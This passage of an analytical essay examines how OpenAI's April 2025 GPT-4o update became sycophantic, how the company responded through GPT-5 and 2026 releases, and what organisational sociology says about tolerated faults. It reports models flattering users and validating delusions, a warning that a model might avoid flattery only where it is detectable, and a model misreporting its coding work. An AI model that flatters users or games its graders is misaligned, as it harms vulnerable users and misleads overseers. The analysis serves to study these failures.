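OpenAI calls that explanation an "early assessment" and has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. A proper test would require training a version of the model with each combination of the suspected changes, keeping everything else the same. Three changes would require eight versions. Running the same sycophancy tests on all eight would show how much each change contributed and whether the changes reinforced one another. Only OpenAI could do this, because outsiders have neither the thumbs data nor the training code.

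Reporting from later in the year supports the view that user feedback played a role, but does not measure how large that role was. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift towards one-click reactions, and away from professionals' evaluations of answers, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and significantly raised engagement on the dashboards where OpenAI tracks daily users. In the closest published experiment, Meta trained a model on heart reactions. The model became more cheerful, but the experiment did not test for sycophancy.

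The role of memory is even less certain. OpenAI had seen stored information about users make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The later stress test of user profiles by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes it reasonable to suspect that memory contributed, but doesn't show that it did.

The biggest gap in the official explanation is that it doesn't account for GG, the version released on March 27, which was already too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, the April update, it would explain only why HH was worse than GG. GG's sycophancy must have come from something else, such as the example answers, earlier uses of feedback or training for a friendlier manner. The problem may also have started before GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood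 them as no person ever had, and that Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Some of those emails may have arrived before GG's release.

### Designed, emergent or tolerated

There is very little evidence that OpenAI wanted flattery for its own sake. Its rules forbade flattery, and it withdrew the update amid an embarrassment that it could have foreseen if it had planned the behaviour. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said in a public question-and-answer session reported by VentureBeat that the behaviour was not intentional. Her statement alone would be weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rules and the withdrawal.

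Some evidence supports the suspicion that OpenAI used flattery to bring people back. It tracked daily returns, chose a version, HH, that did better on them, and found that relying on user reactions raised engagement. When it withdrew HH, it returned to GG, which was less blatant but still too sycophantic, roughly as one would expect of a company that wanted to keep the benefit. But nobody has produced a message or test result showing that staff attributed HH's higher return rate to flattery and chose HH for that reason. HH may also have been better at other things, and the reporters say OpenAI returned to GG because of its skill in maths, science and coding.

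Whether the flattery was a foreseen side effect depends on how much the team knew when it added the thumbs reward. By April 2025, researchers widely knew that people's approval can favour agreement. OpenAI employees had a related argument as early as 2020, over whether the companion app Replika should be allowed to run on the company's models. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But a team can know of a general risk without knowing that this reward, at this weight, would make this model fawn. The training decision therefore narrowly fails the stricter test for a choice.

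"Emergent" therefore better describes what happened in training. Engineers added signals that each seemed useful, but the combination rewarded flattery, and staff had to search for the cause afterwards. A team that had estimated the reward gap beforehand, using the method Shapira and colleagues later described, might have foreseen the accident.

For the launch, however, the evidence that OpenAI tolerated sycophancy is strong, because most of it comes from the company itself. OpenAI admits that it knew of the risk, had no test for it, heard doubts from its testers and launched because users seemed happy. The dispute over the Slack channel affects only how serious the toleration was, since a company that could easily have found out is in much the same position as one that knew. The return to GG is an even clearer case, because by then Altman had named the fault in public.

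### The reforms OpenAI promised

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to change the model, the company's review process and what it tells users. Most of these changes address a particular failure in April.

| Failure or limit | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| No deployment test for sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other test sets and A/B tests |
| Problems of behaviour could not block a launch | Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one |
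| Good figures outweighed testers' doubts | Give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good |
| The Model Spec had a rule but no matching test | Better evaluate how well models follow the Spec |
| Few users could comment before launch | Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases |
| Short-term feedback counted for too much | Weight long-term user satisfaction heavily |
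| The model leaned towards flattery | Refine training methods and system prompts, and add safeguards for honesty |
| One default personality had to suit everyone | Offer a choice of personalities and real-time adjustment, and seek broader public input on the defaults |
| Release notes said too little | Announce even subtle updates, and include known limitations |

OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work, and said it would give this use more attention.

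The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence matters most, because it fits the April case almost exactly. Under such a rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH. But OpenAI did not say how much unease would be enough to block a launch, who would judge it, or whether anyone outside the product team could insist on a block. It also had not disclosed who approved HH or what scores a model needs for release, both of which Georgetown Law listed among its open questions that July. Without these details, the same managers could judge the same evidence too vague to justify a delay and say they had followed the new process.

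Two of the other promises could even work against the aim. Long-term satisfaction can reward flattery just as short-term clicks do. A choice of personalities lets users ask for more criticism, as Jang hoped some would, or for less. Training against sycophancy tests can also backfire. Adler, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, warned that a model told not to be sycophantic may learn only to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". A version of HH with that habit would have drawn less mockery and might have stayed in service much longer.

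## What companies did after the rollback

By May 2025, OpenAI had publicly described the fault, so it could no longer claim not to know about it. Its later actions are therefore better evidence of what it wanted than the April launch. If the flattery was an accident, we would expect OpenAI to change its training and measure the result, but if the company valued the flattery, we would expect it to keep as much as users would tolerate.

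### Training sycophancy out of GPT-5

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for about 100 days after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one case, the chatbot told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. We can't tell from these cases how common such crises were, or what would have happened to these people without ChatGPT, and some of the cases began before the April update. But they made it harder to dismiss flattery as an annoyance. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in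 long conversations.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests published with the model, the company addressed sycophancy by scoring the model's answers in conversations that resembled real traffic and using the score as a reward in training. In April it had rewritten the system prompt as an emergency measure, but it now said that changing the prompt has a more limited effect than further training.

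On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the fast GPT-5 model that succeeded it scored 0.052, and a slower GPT-5 model that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also graded random samples of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This method improved on the A/B test in April because it measured whether the new model flattered people as well as whether they liked it.

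OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH, the version it had withdrawn, so the same figures also show how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. A fall of 69% to 75% means that the GPT-4o still in service was sycophantic three to four times as often as GPT-5. OpenAI fixed much of this within about three months, using a method that Papadatos and Freedman had tried on a small scale in 2024, so it could probably have done so earlier.

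The size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't say how common sycophancy was in real traffic beforehand, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. It also doesn't say whether the same grader supplied the training reward and measured the result. If so, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects, much as Steven Adler had warned in April.

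Outside tests give some reassurance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. MIT researchers found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises but still weak when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Neither test covered everyday flattery, such as praise for a poor business plan.

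OpenAI kept learning from users' reactions. GPT-5 included a router, a program that decides which model should answer each message. The company trained it continuously on signals such as which answers people preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness, so a popular wrong answer would still count against a model on one measure.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, reported that some users called the new model stiff and robotic. After many requests from paying customers, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and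 conversational style.

Restoring GPT-4o for users who knew it and asked for it back is different from giving it to everyone by default. But OpenAI's Model Spec lets users switch off the rule against sycophancy only by explicit instruction, and choosing a familiar model from a menu isn't an instruction to flatter. A user who wanted GPT-4o for its playful prose might have received its bad advice as well.

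On 3 October, OpenAI updated its default model to recognise distress more reliably. OpenAI says it consulted more than 170 mental health experts on this work and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In mid-October, Sam Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore become friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations.

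That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

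The memo is the best evidence that OpenAI's commercial incentives remained after the rollback. It isn't evidence that Turley asked for more flattery, since a team can gain 5% more daily users with better search, faster answers or a cheaper subscription. But Turley named lack of connection as a weakness, and the most obvious ways to address it were warmth and validation. Staff who received the memo would have had a reason to make the model more pleasant and a number to judge success by. Nothing reported about the memo suggests a matching target for limiting sycophancy.

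OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT as a competitor to human interaction for some time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described a "super assistant" competing with human interaction "in the broader game". A team with that goal could count more daily visits as success even if they came at the expense of users' friendships.

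### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and that it had worked the feedback about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now set a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI didn't mention sycophancy in the announcement, but *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

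The share of users choosing GPT-4o is small, but their number is uncertain. Fortune (2026) estimated it at about 100,000, or 0.1% of an assumed 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000. If OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, the share would also be higher among people who could select it.

Some users protested the withdrawal of GPT‑4o. They told one another that GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength, and partly blamed the guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health problems and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". The protest is evidence of real attachment, and the withdrawal was probably a loss for some of these users. But the guardrails were meant to discourage this kind of attachment, so fully satisfying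 these users would have meant giving up part of the safety work.

OpenAI did eventually withdraw its most sycophantic model from ChatGPT even though this angered users attached to it, which a company intent on keeping every such user would not have done. But it waited until six months after releasing a better model, when few people still used the old one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the models remain available through its API, so other companies can still build products with them.

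### Sycophancy results in 2026

By August 2026, ChatGPT's default models belonged to the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's system card for that release, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), contains no sycophancy score. It reports results for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, from long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out a bad response. These tests are harder and more realistic than a fixed list of single questions. But they don't measure sycophancy, because an assistant can call a hopeless business plan brilliant without encouraging anyone to depend on it.

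OpenAI may have left the score out for an innocent reason. It has stopped publishing results from other tests once its models pass them almost every time, and GPT-5's score was already low in 2025. OpenAI may also still run the test internally. But since releasing GPT-5, it has made ChatGPT warmer and given users controls to make it warmer still, and experiments on other models have linked warmth training to more errors. Repeating the August 2025 test on the newer models, with each personality setting, would show whether OpenAI had made ChatGPT warmer without causing more of these errors.

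OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven points about the launch's safety that the company considers most important. They mostly concern hacking ability, resistance to manipulation, and whether the model stays within its instructions when it acts on a computer. None of them concerns sycophancy. In tests reported later in the card, Astra did better than its predecessor in conversations that test emotional reliance, and at maximum effort it misreported its own coding work a quarter as often. But a model that reports its own failures more readily may still be slow to point out a user's mistakes.

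Anthropic has continued to report on sycophancy, and said its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on it than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a fact-check of companies' announcements. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic calls sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction. It also says Sonnet 5 is less well aligned overall than Anthropic's larger recent models.

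| Model | What the company measured | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast model | Answers to fixed messages | 64% lower | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5, fast model | Random sample of answers in A/B tests | 69% to 75% lower | GPT-4o |
| Claude 4.5 models | Anthropic's Petri test set | 70% to 85% lower | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Alignment assessment | "Markedly improved" | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

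These similar percentages aren't comparable, because each company measures progress from its own starting point. Suppose one assistant goes from endorsing 20% of false claims to 6%, and another goes from 5% to 1.5%. Both companies can report a 70% reduction, although the first assistant still endorses a larger share of false claims than the second did before it improved.

The unit of counting matters as well. OpenAI's A/B figure comes from individual answers, while Anthropic's study of people seeking personal guidance counted whole conversations. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being sycophantic, a conversation with ten answers would contain at least one

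1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

of the time. In practice, sycophantic answers probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but a per-answer rate and a per-conversation rate would still differ for the same assistant.

A single outside test for every company would solve these problems, but a model's rank would depend on which fault the test measures, as the opposite results for Google's Gemini showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' stress test of user profiles, which covered five companies' models, is a fairer comparison than anything in the companies' own cards. But it measures only how much worse a profile makes each model, and it comes from Meta, which competes with the other four.

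### OpenAI's promises, checked

OpenAI's promises of spring 2025 were specific enough to compare with its later conduct.

| Promise | Later record |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5, but none in the August 2026 card |
| Improve fixed tests and A/B tests | The GPT-5 A/B tests measured sycophancy directly, and OpenAI later piloted a test on recent real conversations |
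| Let problems of behaviour block a launch | Hard to verify; a significant decline on a self-harm test did not block an update in August 2026 |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | Not visible from outside |
| Weight long-term satisfaction heavily | No clear public evidence; one known goal from October 2025 concerned daily use |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept by October 2025, with finer controls later |
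| Announce even small updates and their limitations | Largely kept; some cards include unfavourable results |

The table omits OpenAI's promise of an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch, because the promise covered only "some cases" and OpenAI could keep it by doing very little.

OpenAI piloted a promising improvement to its testing before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled those replies for safety problems. OpenAI could use the same method to count unearned praise before a model's release. HH would probably have failed such a test, since its flattery showed up in ordinary conversations within a day or two.

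Companies have a better record of disclosing limitations than of publishing sycophancy scores. OpenAI announced the GPT-4o update in April 2025 with a few favourable lines. Its announcement of the August 2026 ChatGPT update directed readers to a system card that disclosed a decline on a sensitive test. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its system cards, lists documents for incremental updates as well as new models, including two for changes to the GPT-6 family in October 2026.

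GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, a decline that is the closest public parallel to the April launch. In live tests, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses. It launched the model, said it would keep monitoring, and promised to investigate why the two results differed.

OpenAI again gave a good result with live users more weight than a warning from another test. The decision was more defensible than the one in April, because this time OpenAI looked for bad responses in the live test instead of relying only on users' approval, and it published the conflicting results. But a live test can easily miss a change in rare conversations. Suppose each version has 150 conversations about self-harm, and the share with a bad response rises from 10% to 15% (invented figures). That would add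 seven or eight bad conversations, while chance alone typically moves the difference by about six. OpenAI hasn't said how many relevant conversations it examined, so outsiders can't tell whether the live result was reassuring or the test was too small to detect harm.

It is harder to establish whether the promise to block launches has ever stopped a model for being too flattering. A model that OpenAI holds back gets no system card, and engineers may fix a fault before it reaches a formal decision, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence either way. OpenAI has set firm requirements when it considered the danger serious enough. Before letting staff use Astra widely as a coding agent, it introduced a period of restricted use and alignment evaluations that the model had to pass, which covered dangerous actions by a model with advanced hacking skills. A similar public rule for sycophancy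 would state the score at which a launch stops and who may overrule it.

### The people who read the conversations

A person or a program has to read a conversation to detect that a user has begun to believe he lives in a computer simulation, because usage figures can't show it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It has since started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if a child seems to be planning self-harm.

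After GPT-5's release, a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since many people have them without using a chatbot. Altman had spoken of "a very small percentage of users", but mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this description may understate the risk. Some studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, and these people may be especially vulnerable to constant validation.

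These numbers are far more than a small staff can handle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that trawls through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One former member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. If each of the 560,000 people had one conversation a week that needed reading, and a reviewer could read 100 a day (an invented rate), the company would need about 1,100 full-time reviewers. Automatic filters can reduce the load, but then reviewers see only what the filters flag.

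Other people read users' conversations to improve the models. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked internal documents that this work exposes readers to users' sensitive personal information. Careful reading could correct for some weaknesses of thumbs-up clicks, because a reader can notice when a satisfied user has received terrible advice. But strangers may also read what users tell ChatGPT in confidence. A company that wants to know how its assistant affects people has to intrude on users' privacy to some extent, and it should tell them so plainly.

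These reviewers help show whether a company tolerated flattery, because they see harm that the usage dashboards leave out. If their reports reached the people who approve launches, managers could no longer say that the figures had looked good. If the reports arrived too late or went to a separate department, the company would have had evidence of harm but not acted on it.

### The case for a warmer assistant

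OpenAI can reasonably defend much of this record. Adults asked for a friendlier assistant, and the company speaks of "treating adults like adults". An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, and a user who selects a friendly style may just want encouragement while learning to code. The Chai Research experiment with less frustrating replies also suggested that users return for reasons other than flattery.

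Overcorrecting for flattery also does harm. OpenAI has promised to reduce "preachy" answers and needless refusals, and Anthropic tracks whether its models are too discouraging for a similar reason. Since users are probably right more often than wrong, even a small rise in unwarranted criticism can add more errors than the training prevents. Suppose users make 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid. If training reduces the number of false claims that an assistant endorses from 20 to 6, it prevents 14 errors. If the assistant also starts to dispute another 2% of the valid claims, it makes 18 new ones.

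Endorsing one delusion may do more harm than many needless quibbles. But the arithmetic shows why a falling sycophancy score isn't enough evidence of progress. A company should publish it next to the rate at which the assistant wrongly contradicts people. Choosing a friendly voice doesn't mean agreeing to worse information, so the argument about adult choice would be much stronger if users could see both figures for each personality setting.

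### What OpenAI corrected and what it tolerated

OpenAI trained its default model, GPT-5, to flatter much less, checked the result on real conversations, and released it in a competitive market, where some customers disliked it. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that the company wanted flattery whatever the consequences, and it suggests that OpenAI regarded flattery as a fault.

OpenAI tolerated sycophancy by keeping GPT-4o available and later by no longer publishing a sycophancy score. After its chief executive called recent versions of the model too sycophantic, the company kept it as the default for the summer, restored it for subscribers and continued to sell it to developers. It then made ChatGPT warmer again while pursuing a target for daily use. The added warmth doesn't prove that sycophancy returned, and a good test result could show that it didn't. OpenAI had such a test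 in August 2025, but a year later its system card for ChatGPT's new default models included no sycophancy score.

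## How organisations come to accept a known fault

Critics who call the flattery deliberate think OpenAI's managers accepted it because it brought people back. OpenAI says reasonable changes to its training had an unintended effect. Sociologists have tested both kinds of explanation on other organisations, sometimes with far better access to internal records than outsiders have had at OpenAI. Some found that a group can know about a fault and come to accept it without plotting to do so.

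### Calculation and accident

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), examines what scholars call the "amoral calculator" model of corporate wrongdoing. Under this model, managers break a rule whenever

expected gain > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

Vaughan considers the evidence thin for the model that explains misconduct as a weighing of costs and benefits, because researchers have seldom been able to study such decisions while managers were making them. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Some famous cases do seem to fit the model. Executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment admitted that they had known it was illegal, and an internal Ford memo about a flaw in the Pinto set the cost of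 a redesign against the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each.

Nobody has produced a document in which OpenAI's managers weigh the return visits flattery would bring against the complaints it would cause, as we would expect if they were amoral calculators. The public embarrassment also came quickly, which suggests that anyone who did make this calculation made it badly. The amoral calculator model fits the return to GG, the March version, somewhat better. OpenAI's leaders knew that GG was too sycophantic and kept it because it was good at maths, science and coding. That was a calculation, though not obviously an amoral one, since users benefit from those skills too.

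In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions have results that nobody expected. People may know too little, or rely on habits that worked before. They may also want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any other, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its statement of 29 April 2025, when it admitted that it had paid too much attention to immediate reactions and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

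However, people can anticipate a consequence without intending it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before April, but they may not have anticipated that these changes, combined, would produce so much of it. Merton's account therefore explains the training better than the launch, because testers had found something wrong with the model before the launch.

### Booster damage at NASA

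Both explanations focus on what particular people knew and wanted when they made a decision. Vaughan's best-known work, on the space shuttle Challenger, traces how such a decision can grow out of years of earlier ones. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. Vaughan at first expected to find a typical case of misconduct. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official commission's report made NASA seem to have "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

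She then worked through archives of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejected her initial view and concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even in actions that the commission had called violations.

Boosters had come back damaged from several earlier flights, although engineers had predicted no such damage. Each time, the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. They looked for a cause, usually found one specific to that flight, fixed it, and ran tests that persuaded them the risk was acceptable. Several flights without damage might follow. When new damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted, so the amount they would accept grew. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Damage that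 came all at once or on every flight would have been a much stronger warning.

Two features of the organisation kept this going. The first was pressure to fly, because NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would fly many times a year and earn money by carrying satellites. Vaughan argues that engineers as well as managers absorbed this concern with cost and schedule, and that it affected which options seemed reasonable to them before they consciously weighed any.

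She calls the other feature structural secrecy: the ordinary structure of a large organisation keeps people from knowing what happens elsewhere in it, even when nobody is hiding anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the officials who reviewed each launch depended on what the engineers closest to each part told them. They could challenge a weak argument in a presentation, but they were unlikely to find a mistaken assumption underneath it.

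If something similar happened at OpenAI, staff would have noticed milder flattery in earlier versions of GPT-4o, discussed it, and gradually come to treat it as part of the model's character. This is consistent with the known facts. OpenAI had released several updates within a year and had been discussing the risk "for a while". Testers compared HH, the April version, with GG, a model that already flattered people too much. Structural secrecy is also plausible, because the company's research on related problems had not become part of the release process.

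The return to GG is not an example of normalisation, because people who have normalised a fault no longer regard it as one. Sam Altman had publicly called the recent versions too sycophantic before the company restored one of them, so the company knowingly accepted the fault as a trade-off. Normalisation may still explain the launch, but nobody has published what testers wrote about the earlier updates.

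The cases differ in two large ways. NASA's engineers had years to get used to booster damage, whereas HH replaced GG after about four weeks, and GPT-4o itself was less than a year old. OpenAI's staff had less time to get used to a fault, although they also went through new versions much faster. The second difference is that engineers can measure the damage to a seal and compare it with a design that allows for none, but no design sets a limit on undeserved compliments. Testers therefore can't show that a new version has crossed a limit, which makes gradual acceptance easier and makes it harder for outsiders to prove that it happened.

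### The teleconference and the A/B test

On the evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a telephone conference about the unusually cold forecast. For the first time, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against launching. They had rushed to be ready before midnight, when costly preparations at the launch site would begin, and had divided the charts among themselves without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument, and they challenged the engineers more harshly than usual.

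The contractor's staff then left the line to confer. Their managers overruled the engineers, came back and recommended launching. There was no video link, so people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that people at the other sites expected them to stop the launch. One person who feared a catastrophe said nothing, because NASA's customs limited who could speak in such a discussion.

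The engineers had the data to convince NASA, although many of them said afterwards that they hadn't. They had not analysed it in the right way. Two investigators who weren't engineers later charted booster damage against temperature for all the launches, and the connection with cold was plain. Vaughan reports that nobody at the conference thought of making that chart.

At OpenAI too, experienced people had misgivings that they had not quantified, while the available numbers supported a launch. A simple count of unearned praise in HH's and GG's answers could have helped them as well. In both organisations, the doubters had to make the case against going ahead, and nobody with authority arranged the work that might have given them the evidence.

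Vaughan thinks that NASA applied the wrong standard of proof. Strict quantitative analysis may make a decision to launch safer. For a decision not to launch in unfamiliar conditions, she argues, the observations and intuition of the experts closest to the equipment would have been an appropriate basis. A simple rule makes the point more precise. It is worth waiting if

probability of a serious fault × harm that waiting would prevent > cost of waiting

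If the harm would be ten times as bad as a delay, doubts justify waiting once the probability of harm exceeds 10%, and if it would be a thousand times as bad, 0.1% is enough. NASA was risking seven lives to avoid a delay, so it should have needed very little persuading to wait. OpenAI could withdraw its update, and did so in about a day once it decided to, so its managers could reasonably ask for stronger grounds for a delay.

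OpenAI could withdraw the model but could not undo what people had already done on its advice. Being able to reverse a launch can also make a company less careful beforehand, because it can rely on users to find the faults. Users then bear the harm from those faults, while the company saves a week.

Another difference is less favourable to OpenAI. People at NASA's end of the line didn't know that the engineers still objected, but OpenAI's managers knew that some testers had doubts and, by the company's own account, debated whether those doubts were enough to stop the launch. Structural secrecy can explain why the managers may not have heard the word "sycophantic", but not why they didn't ask the testers what felt wrong. However, the contractor's engineers named a physical danger and recommended against launching, while OpenAI's testers, as far as the public record shows, said something vaguer.

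### One goal at a time

Vaughan's theory explains more about how people get used to a fault than about what makes an organisation start looking for one. Richard Cyert and James March proposed an answer in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They started from the fact that people in a company want different things and nobody can attend to everything at once. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and Organizations* that a company can cope with conflicting goals by dealing with them in turn. A factory might concentrate on steady production for a while and then on satisfying customers, without ever deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

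A target determines when attention moves. Cyert and March called it an aspiration level, the result below which people consider performance unsatisfactory:

search for a solution begins when result < aspiration level

While results stay above their target, managers have no particular reason to look for trouble. When results fall below it, people look for an answer close to the symptom. For example, a company that misses its sales target will examine its sales methods before it reconsiders the product.

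In April 2025, OpenAI's model version HH did well on return rates, and there was no launch test that could have shown it was too sycophantic. Cyert and March would expect managers to end the discussion once the figures were good, even if they sincerely disliked flattery. They would also expect OpenAI to search seriously for the cause only after another sign of failure, in this case public ridicule.

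OpenAI's actions over the following months fit the idea that organisations attend to their goals one at a time. It first trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, then turned to growth with Nick Turley's "Code Orange" message in October.

Other facts fit less well. Staff were already developing sycophancy tests when HH came out, so some of the search began before the public complaints. In October 2025 the company was working on both users' distress and growth. Cyert and March's theory can accommodate this, because different departments may pursue different goals at the same time. But because the theory allows both patterns, neither is strong evidence for it. A stronger test would be whether the people who approve launches ever had a growth target and a limit on sycophancy in front of them at the same time.

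Measuring sycophancy wouldn't be enough if the target moved with the results. In Cyert and March's theory, aspirations adjust to experience. Suppose a company's actual and expected rates of sycophancy both start at 10%, and after each release the expected rate moves halfway towards the latest result. The company investigates only if a release exceeds the expected rate by 5 points. If the actual rate rises by 2 points with each release, the gap between result and expectation levels off at nearly 4 points. After ten releases, the rate has reached 30% and nobody has investigated. Deviance can become normal in this way even in an organisation that measures every release, but a fixed limit on the rate would prevent it.

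Research suggests that other technology companies also commonly give less weight to what they can't measure. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed people who worked on the ethics of AI products. These workers struggled to get attention for ethical problems in companies organised around product launches, partly because managers set goals as metrics and ethics is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. The study is not about OpenAI or sycophancy, so it can't explain the April decision, but it does make the Model Behavior team's situation look less peculiar to one company.

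### Measures that become targets

Cyert and March explain why managers neglect what they don't measure. The measures they do use can also go wrong. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments judge whether their programmes work. His rule, now called Campbell's law, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. *Campbell's Law*, an encyclopedia-style entry, gives his example of police forces judged by the share of crimes they solve. Officers may corrupt the figure by not recording a complaint until they have solved the case, and may corrupt police work itself by pressing suspects to confess to crimes they didn't commit.

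Campbell's rule predicts that thumbs-up clicks will become a worse guide to quality as they gain influence over training and launches. The Meta model trained on heart reactions produced stray goodbyes, which supports this. HH appears to be a similar case, since it flattered people heavily and they liked it in the A/B test.

The police in Campbell's example knew what the indicator rewarded and adjusted their conduct, but nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI falsified a figure or coached users to click. Reinforcement learning can corrupt a measure even if every employee behaves honestly, so a company that watches only for cheating by its staff will miss the problem.

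OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If so, the company could keep using thumbs-down clicks to find faulty answers while giving thumbs-up clicks less weight, although users may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they didn't want to hear.

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a subtler effect in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), which examines how American law schools responded to a magazine's annual rankings. Some schools manipulated their numbers, for example by moving students with low test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count. Others made real changes, moving money towards whatever raised their rank, and staff began to think of a good school as one that ranked well. Espeland and Sauder also describe how reducing different qualities to a single scale makes comparison easy but also makes it easy to ignore the qualities left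 out.

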